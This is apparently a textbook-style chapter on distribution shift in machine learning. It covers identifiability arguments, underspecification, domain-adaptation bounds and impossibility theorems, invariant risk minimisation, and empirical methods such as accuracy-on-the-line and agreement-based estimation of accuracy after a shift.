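In three architectures, the advantage of gradient-based training over the most common kind of network that fits the training data perfectly generally shrank as the training set grew. If this continued at realistic sizes, the architecture and the data would determine most of the error, and theories that leave out the optimiser would become more accurate. That is a large extrapolation from 600 images and two-valued weights. Competition networks with the same architecture and training set also differed widely in accuracy, which counts against the extrapolation.

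## Why training data cannot settle behaviour on different data

The bounds, kernel formulas and scaling laws described so far all concern new data from the training distribution. If the distribution changes, a network with excellent test results may get almost all of the new inputs right or almost all of them wrong. Theorists have looked for extra assumptions that would limit the error, but most are hard to check without labels from the new distribution.

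### Three kinds of shift

A distribution of labelled examples specifies how often each input occurs and which label goes with it. Under covariate shift, only the input frequencies change. An eye clinic that buys a new camera, for example, gets photographs with different colours and sharpness, but the correct diagnosis for any given photograph stays the same.

Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients has an error rate of 12.5% on a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, and 5.15% in a screening programme where 1% do. Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to deal with, because the new error rate can be calculated from the new share of cases and two error rates measured on held-out data. The calculation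 goes wrong if the screening programme also finds milder cases, because the X-rays of pneumonia patients would then look different too.

In the third kind of shift, the relation between input and label changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. In its training images, an unmarked lesion was probably harmless. If the network is applied to images taken before any doctor has marked the lesions, an unmarked lesion is more likely to be cancerous than it was in training.

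### The identifiability argument

The argument that training data cannot determine behaviour after a shift has three premises:

1. Many functions that a network can represent fit the training data equally well.
2. Some of these functions disagree on inputs that the training distribution rarely or never produces.
3. Held-out examples come from the training distribution, so functions that agree there get the same score.

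It follows that the learning method's inductive bias, not the data, determines what the network does on unfamiliar inputs.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example with photographs of cats and dogs. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the top-left pixel is yellow and 0 if it is red. The pixel is red in every training photograph, so a network that has learned $x_1$ gives the same answers on them as one that has learned $x_1\oplus x_2$ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Both networks also correctly classify every held-out photograph with a red corner. On photographs with a yellow corner, the first network is still always right, but the second is always wrong.

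The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, something is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Goodman argued that simplicity does not decide between the two, because which word is simpler depends on the vocabulary. We need a date to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green thereafter) would need one to define "green", as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

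The third premise holds exactly when two functions agree on every possible training input, as in the pixel example. If they differ slightly, enough data can reveal which is correct. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how much is enough. Two candidate processes differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (root mean square) over the training range, and the measurements contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any test based on $n$ training examples, the probability of choosing the correct process, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

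$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. For a difference of one hundredth of the noise, this is 52% with 100 examples, 69% with 10,000 and almost 100% with a million. Large datasets therefore weaken the argument where the candidates differ at all, but when $\varepsilon=0$ the limit is 50% for any $n$.

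Training data cannot settle how a network should behave on different data if two plausible functions fit the training data almost equally well but diverge elsewhere. This argument doesn't require averaging over all conceivable tasks, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. The sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial are one such pair. They never differ by more than 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noise-free values of the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Its average error was 156% of the average size of the sine, so predicting zero everywhere would have been more accurate. An otherwise identical network that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$ was equally accurate on the training range, but its error on the test range was only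 0.3%.

This clearly shows that the choice of input features can determine behaviour on different data that the training results leave undetermined. It is less useful as a remedy, since a network given $\sin x$ as an input already has the function it is supposed to learn.

### Networks with equal test accuracy

Even if many functions fit the data, training might reliably produce the same kind of function every time. We could then study that kind of function once and use what we learned to predict how newly trained networks would behave. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data.

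They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest intensity. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and surroundings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
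|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The small differences in ordinary accuracy did not predict which copies would be more accurate on corrupted images. A theory that takes only the architecture, the data and the training settings as inputs therefore cannot predict an individual ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images much more closely than to within about five percentage points. On ObjectNet, however, the copies differed by only a few tenths of a point, while their average accuracy was 50 points lower than on ImageNet. The random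 seed therefore explains little of that drop, and a theory that predicted average accuracy would still be valuable.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation elsewhere. They trained five copies of the language model BERT separately, then adapted each one 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. All 100 models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But how strongly they associated professions with men or women varied widely, and the correlation of these associations with US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The performance of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test set, although there were only 287 such photographs.

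Simple models can be underspecified too. In a standard epidemic model, the early growth rate is $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine only this difference. The values $\beta=1.1$, $D=1$ and $\beta=0.15$, $D=20$ both give growth of 0.1 per day, but the share of the population infected at the same time peaks at 0.4% in the first case and 30% in the second. Even with the correct equations, a forecaster cannot tell from early data which epidemic is under way. Epidemiologists solve this by measuring $D$ in patients, which provides information from outside the training data.

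D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the problem with the ink marks. The best classifier for the marked images has to use the marks, so more accurate training makes the failure more likely. In an underspecified problem, some of the networks with equal test scores may perform well after the shift, but the training procedure does not favour them. A better selection criterion could then improve performance after the shift without lowering accuracy on the original test data.

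### A bound with a divergence term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound on the error after a shift. For every function $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_D(h)+\tfrac12\,d(D,D')+\lambda$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors on the old and the new distribution that any single function in the class achieves. The divergence $d$ measures how differently pairs of functions in the class can behave on the two distributions:

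$$d(D,D')=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_{D}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{D'}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|$$

The proof compares $h$ with the function $h^*$ that achieves the joint error. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\frac12d$ higher on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

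Anyone with unlabeled inputs from both settings can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier in the class of disagreements between pairs in $\mathcal H$ is wrong on 45% of the inputs from each setting, the divergence is $2(1-0.9)=0.2$. If the error on the old data is 5% and the joint error is 2%, the bound is 17%.

A single pixel can make the bound useless. In the cat and dog example, the functions $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$ always agree on the training distribution but disagree on every photograph with a yellow corner. The divergence is therefore 2 and the bound is at least 100%, even for $x_1$, which makes no mistakes. Aaronson and colleagues consider the condition far too strong for this reason. However, no bound that covers the whole class could be lower, because the class includes $x_1\oplus x_2$, which is wrong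 on every new photograph.

The divergence estimate also has a sampling error that grows with the VC dimension of the class. For the ResNet-20, with an estimated VC dimension of 67 million, the theorem's bound on this error is about 70,000 percentage points when using 50,000 unlabeled images from each setting. The joint error is a worse obstacle because measuring it requires labels from the new setting.

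Some engineers try to make the divergence small by training a network to represent old and new inputs in similar ways. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that the theory behind this method assumes a fixed representation and doesn't account for the information that a learned one may discard. In the extreme case, a network that represents every input by the same number has a divergence of zero but can't tell cats from dogs. The paper offers another bound, which requires only that the old inputs cover the range of the new ones, even if some kinds of input are more common in one set than in the other.

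### The impossibility theorems

Since the joint error is unobservable, it would be convenient to replace it with another assumption, and covariate shift is the usual choice. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this does not work. In their setting, the learner has labeled examples from the old distribution and unlabeled inputs from the new one. A small divergence and a small joint error together are sufficient for learning. Their two theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of these:

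- Covariate shift and a small joint error are not sufficient, for any class that contains something like a set of thresholds on a line.
- Covariate shift and a small divergence are not sufficient, for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

In both cases, for every learning algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, some labeling meets the assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

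The second theorem has a simple construction using 2,000 points on a line, numbered in order. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered ones. Any interval contains almost the same number of each, so the divergence for threshold functions is at most 0.002. The new points may be all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no point is in both sets and so none changes its label. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so whatever it predicts, its error rates on the new points in the two cases add up to 100%.

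Ben-David and colleagues argue that the result still holds if the missing points have a tiny probability in training, so the old and new inputs need not be completely separate. For photographs, assuming no overlap matters little anyway, since a camera almost never produces the same image twice. Ben-David and Urner later showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under much stronger assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

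Re-weighting, a popular correction that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new inputs, faces the same difficulty. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only a tenth of the training inputs. Re-weighting moves it to 1. If the new inputs still have label 1, ordinary training misclassifies all of them and re-weighting none. If they have label 0 instead, the results are reversed. The labeled training data and the unlabeled new inputs are identical in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether re-weighting will help.

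### The sparsity theorem

Aaronson and colleagues replace closeness of the whole distributions with a weaker condition. They consider inputs with $n$ separate features and functions that are $k$-sparse, meaning that they depend on at most $k$ of those features. The true rule $f$ and the learned function $h$ must both be sparse, and the old and new distributions must match on the features that $f$ or $h$ uses. All other features may change in any way. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the functions available once the $k$ features are chosen. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, it is then enough to have

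$$m\approx\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}$$

training examples. With high probability, every $k$-sparse function that fits them all has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every new distribution that meets the condition. The proof is short. Whether $f$ and $h$ disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. Since those features have the same joint distribution in both settings, the two functions disagree equally often in both, and the ordinary sample-size theorem limits how often that is.

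If there are 10,000 features and each rule applies a linear threshold to five of them, then $d=6$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and natural logarithms, the expression gives $(6+46)/0.1=520$. The constants that Aaronson and colleagues prove, together with the sample-size formula of Blumer and colleagues, raise this to about 270,000 examples. A million features would raise it only to about 400,000, because the term for finding the relevant features grows logarithmically with the total number of features. Without the restriction to five features, a linear threshold on 10,000 features would require 5.6 million examples, and the guarantee would hold only for the original distribution.

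The pixel example shows why the features of the learned function must match too. The true rule uses only $x_1$, whose distribution stays the same, but $x_1\oplus x_2$ is also 2-sparse and fits all the training data. If the theorem required a match only on $x_1$, it would wrongly guarantee that this function works on photographs with yellow corners. The features of the true rule must match because, if the rule depends on $x_3$ and $x_3$ always equalled $x_1$ in training, a network that learned $x_1$ will fail on inputs where the two differ.

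Exact matching is not necessary. It is enough that any event with a probability of at least $\epsilon$ in the new setting was at least $r$ times as probable in training, as far as the relevant features are concerned. The required number of examples then grows by a factor of about $1/r$. When the labels follow no single rule, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h)\le\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon$$

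where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training-distribution error in the class and $\lambda$ is again the joint error. With $\mathrm{opt}=5\%$, $\lambda=12\%$ and $r=0.5$, the guaranteed error is 34% plus $\epsilon$. The unobservable joint error is back, and this is where a changed relation between inputs and labels enters the bound.

Sparsity also offers an answer to Goodman. The rule "emeralds are green" uses one feature, the kind of stone, while the grue rule also uses the date. Goodman's objection still applies, because someone has to choose the features first, and if grueness is a basic feature, the green rule is the one that needs the date. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume that the world comes to us through distinguished features. They also prove a version of their result for functions that depend on a few directions in the input space, and this version holds however the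 coordinates are rotated. It does not remove the objection, because replacing green with grue is not a rotation.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with US census data. They trained linear classifiers on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, then tested them on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the coefficients controlled how many columns each classifier used. Accuracy is averaged over the two income groups.

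| Columns used | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

When the number of columns rises from 102 to 702, accuracy hardly changes in California but falls by more than nine percentage points in Texas, a drop that the Californian results alone would not have revealed.

The experiment supports a preference for sparse classifiers, but it does not test the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues compared the distributions of single columns, whereas the theorem's condition concerns the joint distribution of all relevant columns, including those used by the unknown true rule. Even with noiseless labels, the theorem would also require about four million examples for 102 columns and an error of 10%, but each classifier was trained on about 65,000.

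Before deployment, an engineer can find out which features a simple classifier uses and compare their distributions on unlabeled data. She can't do this for the true rule, because the features it uses are part of what she is trying to learn. For a deep network that uses every pixel, the basic form of the theorem requires the distribution of whole images to match.

### Invariant risk minimisation

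If data come from several known settings, such as different hospitals, one can look for patterns that hold in all of them. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one classifier $\beta$ on top of it is the best possible in every training setting $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{such that }\beta\text{ minimises }R_e(\Phi,\cdot)\text{ for every }e$$

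$R_e$ is the average loss in setting $e$, and $E$ is the number of settings. If a feature's relation to the label varies between hospitals, the best classifier using that feature should also vary, so the constraint should exclude the feature. In practice, practitioners replace the constraint with a penalty on how far $\beta$ is from the best classifier in each setting.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when invariant risk minimization (IRM) works. In its model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every setting, and $d_e$ others have a relation that changes between settings. All the features are normally distributed, and the learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training settings. If the observed input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the invariant features when $E>d_e$ but relies on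 the changing ones when $E\le d_e$.

IRM can rely on unreliable features if their combination is stable across the training data, as an example with two hospitals shows. The label $y$ is $\pm1$, and two unreliable features have means $2y$ and $y$ in the first hospital and $y$ and $2y$ in the second, each with a standard deviation of 1. IRM would exclude either feature alone, but their sum has mean $3y$ in both hospitals and passes its test exactly. The sign of the sum matches the label 98.3% of the time. If an invariant feature is right 90% of the time, IRM will combine it with the sum, because the combination is right 99.3% of the time in both hospitals. In a third hospital where both unreliable features have mean $-y$, the combination is right only 29% of the time.

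In general, a misleading combination of features must satisfy one equation for each training setting, and it has $d_e$ coefficients, one for each unreliable feature. A solution usually exists until the equations outnumber the coefficients. In the example, a third training hospital with means $y$ and $y$ would have exposed the sum as misleading. With a thousand unreliable features, the engineer would need 1,001 hospitals, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect such features to far outnumber the available settings in complex data.

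*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for nonlinear data, some predictor comes close to minimising the penalised IRM objective and behaves like the ideal invariant predictor near the training settings. In a sufficiently different setting, it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier, and if the unreliable correlations are reversed, it is wrong almost everywhere. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds this predictor. But the IRM objective barely distinguishes it from the ideal one, so the identifiability argument applies to whole settings as well as to single examples. An engineer can count her training settings, but whether she has enough depends on $d_e$, the dimension of the hidden unreliable features, which she cannot determine from the training data.

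### Labeled examples from outside the training range

The identifiability argument no longer applies once labels are available where the candidate functions disagree. A single labeled photograph with a yellow corner separates $x_1$ from $x_1\oplus x_2$. Aguilar and colleagues show that for smooth functions, labels from only slightly beyond the training range can help. If two candidates move apart at a rate $r$ beyond the edge, their typical difference over a strip of width $\delta$ is at least $r\delta/\sqrt3$. When this is ten times their difference inside the training range, telling them apart with the same certainty takes only a hundredth as many examples. But someone still has to know in which direction the data will change, and an engineer who has seen only red corners has no particular reason to photograph a yellow one.

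## Estimating accuracy after a shift from measurements

The theorems on distribution shift allow a network with 95% accuracy on held-out data to have almost any accuracy on new data. In practice, however, an engineer who has tested some networks on both the old and the new data can, for many shifts, predict the next network's accuracy on the new data to within a few percentage points. Researchers have also tried to make such predictions without labels from the new setting, or without any data from it.

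### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks. They tested each model on held-out data and on data from a shifted distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, and accuracy was usually well below the held-out level on the shifted data.

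The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability $a$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D})+b$$

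CIFAR-10.1 is a test set whose makers followed the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted $a=0.842$ and $b=-0.216$ for this set in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the rescaled accuracy is 1.645, and $0.842\times1.645-0.216=1.169$, which corresponds to 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1. A network with 99% on CIFAR-10 should reach 95.9%. People do about equally well on both sets, so the seven-point drop at 95% is specific to the models.

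The table shows how well the line fitted in selected experiments. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another repetition of the procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
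| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repetition of the procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of CIFAR-10 training images moved the model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to wildlife photographs followed a different line from those trained from scratch. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 images without adaptation lay above the usual line, closer to the diagonal.

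A high $R^2$ allows larger errors than it suggests, because the models range from very poor to excellent. If their rescaled accuracies on the new data have a standard deviation of 0.6, an $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 0.06, or about 1.2 percentage points near 88% accuracy. With an $R^2$ of 0.94, the typical error is about 3 points. A close linear fit is therefore compatible with underspecification, in which networks with nearly identical test scores differ by several points after a shift.

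For some shifts, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data hardly follow a line. In Camelyon17, a classifier has to find tumours in tissue samples, and the new samples come from a hospital that used different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced but did not remove it.

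### A Gaussian explanation

Miller and colleagues prove that the line holds in a simple model. The label $y$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability, and the input is normally distributed around $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. After the shift, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$.

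A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its rescaled accuracy on the original data is $\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)$, the distance of the average score from zero in standard deviations. Substituting the new mean and standard deviation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

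The last factor measures how closely the classifier's weights align with the random shift. In $d$ dimensions it is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so when $d$ is large it almost vanishes and every linear classifier lies on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

With $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and 100,000 dimensions, a classifier's accuracy should fall from 95% to 87.5%, and with 95% confidence the random term changes this by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the shift instead points directly against the classifier's weights, the last term becomes $-0.5$ and accuracy drops to 74%. The theorem therefore requires the shift to be independent of what the classifier has learned. An adversary who knows the weights violates this condition, and a change in a spurious feature that many networks have learned may violate it too.

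In this model, guessing stays at 50% accuracy after the shift, so the line has no intercept. The fitted lines do have one, but they also leave the accuracy of guessing nearly unchanged. In the fits of Baek and colleagues, 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, becomes 9.8% on CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2% on CIFAR-10.2, so the slope is almost the only unknown for these two shifts.

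The model also suggests when the line should fail. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so noise of equal strength in all directions is largest, relative to the photographs' own variation, where they vary least. Classifiers that rely on those directions should lose more accuracy than others. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when they added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. This is a success for such a simple model. But the model does not give the slope for a new dataset, and the theory does not yet explain why fog produces a line and ordinary noise does not.

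### Agreement instead of labels

To use the line, an engineer must first know that it exists and what its slope is. Checking either directly requires labels from the new setting, but Baek and colleagues found a way to infer both without them. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on held-out data and on the new data. In their experiments, this agreement followed a line exactly when accuracy did, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

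The simplest version of their method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on held-out data and on unlabeled new data, and record how often each pair agrees.
2. Check on the probit scale that the agreement rates lie on a line.
3. Fit the slope and intercept.
4. Apply them to each network's held-out accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept $-0.205$. It predicts 88.6% accuracy for the network with 95% held-out accuracy, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted with labels. For CIFAR-10.2, the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain, and the agreement line predicts 87.6% where the line fitted with labels predicts 83.6%. An engineer with only unlabeled images would have no warning of this four-point error, because the agreement line fits almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$).

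An engineer can get enough networks from one training run by saving copies along the way. Accuracy estimates made from such copies were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the same accuracy line as networks, but their agreement line has a different slope and intercept. Baek and colleagues do not establish why.

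### Confidence thresholds and an impossibility argument

Garg and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs only one network. A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and the highest of these serves as its confidence. The engineer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the network's accuracy on those examples. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. For example, if the network is right on 90% of held-out examples, and 90% of held-out examples have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 78% of new inputs exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 78%.

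Baek and colleagues compared this method with two others. One is their refinement of it, which also uses how often the network being assessed agrees with other networks on the new data. The other averages the network's confidences. The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| New data | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
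| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

On the first four shifts, both of the better methods come close to passing the tests for a predictive theory, because they estimate accuracy in advance from measurable quantities, usually with a small error. With the agreement method, an engineer can also tell from a poor linear fit that the result shouldn't be trusted, as happened on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs.

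Garg and colleagues also recognised that no method of this kind can work for every shift without further assumptions. Suppose a two-class network is right on 78% of the new inputs. If every label were reversed, the inputs, the confidences and the agreement between networks would stay the same, but the accuracy would fall to 22%. Any estimate based on these quantities is therefore wrong by at least 28 points in one of the two cases. The identifiability argument thus applies to estimating an error as well as to avoiding it. A complete reversal is unlikely, but smaller changes in the relation between inputs and labels cannot be detected from these quantities either. Before using either method, the engineer must know from some other source that this relation has stayed roughly the same.

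### Lines that slope the wrong way

Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two accuracies are sometimes inversely correlated on real datasets, so that the network with the best test score may be a poor choice after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed how wrong labels in the training data can cause this. In their setting, a few signal features determine the label, and the shift changes only the remaining nuisance features. They prove that a linear classifier will fail on the new data if three conditions hold together:

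1. The classifier gives appreciable weight to many nuisance features.
2. On average, the shift moves those features against their weights.
3. The classifier's scores on ordinary inputs are small compared with the total effect of the shift.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 200 nuisance features, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The score then falls by $200\times0.1\times0.5=10$ on average. If no positive score was above 5, the theorem guarantees that the classifier has at least a 99.8% chance of misclassifying each input it had correctly classified as positive.

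Wrong labels lead to the first condition because the signal features cannot account for them, so a model that fits every training label has to use nuisance features to memorise the wrong ones. If the share of wrong labels is fixed, a larger dataset contains more of them. In simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it after the shift.

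The same reversal appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When label noise was added with probability 0.5 and the networks were trained until they fitted every label, those with higher accuracy on the original distribution had lower accuracy after the shift. The correlation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks prevented a perfect fit. The result shows that the correlation can become negative, but not that it often does, because so much label noise is unusual. An engineer can estimate how many labels are wrong and check whether the network has memorised them, but cannot check the second condition in advance because it depends on the direction of the shift.

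The opposite mistake is to see a line where there is none. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained classifiers to predict whether working Americans earn more than \$50,000, using census records that a language model had converted into lists of numbers. Many of the classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. If 60% of people in one state and 75% in another earn less than \$50,000, every classifier that always answers "less" is exactly 60% accurate in the first state and 75% accurate in the second. These classifiers all sit at one point on a plot of accuracy in one state against accuracy in the other. If the others lie some distance away, $R^2$ can be high even when, among those others, accuracy in one state barely predicts accuracy in the other.

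Salaudeen and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2025, arguing that a benchmark meant to test reliance on spurious features should not show a strong positive line, because a network that exploits such a feature gains accuracy on the original data and loses it after the shift. The averaging classifier in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues does this. On this view, many popular benchmarks show the line because their shifts leave the useful correlations mostly intact. The line would then be good evidence of how a network will perform on newly collected data or foggy images, but poor evidence of how it will perform at a new hospital.

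### Ten methods on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance from unlabeled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It scored each method by the Spearman's rank correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies. Like Kendall's, this correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The last column of the table shows how many methods had a correlation above 0.7.

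| New data | Kind of shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement line | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated data collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Other wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Other hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |
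| CelebA | Blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

In the last three datasets, the new data are the group on which a spurious feature misleads the network most. In the CelebA training photographs, blond hair is strongly correlated with being a woman, so networks tend to classify blond men as not blond. They do so with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence cannot detect the errors.

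To check whether the groups' small size was the problem, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each of the seven classes in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups involve no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports the objection of Salaudeen and colleagues. The methods work when the shift makes inputs harder to recognise, but fail when it reverses a correlation that the networks learned to use.

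The benchmark is demanding because it compares models with different architectures, whereas some earlier studies compared only models of the same kind. It is easier in another respect because a method only has to rank the models correctly, which it can do while misjudging every model's accuracy by 20 points.

### Language models

Language models have a counterpart of the accuracy line. If one plots a series of models by their loss on one text collection and their loss on another, the points tend to follow a shifted power law:

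$$L'-E'\approx K\,(L-E)^{\kappa}$$

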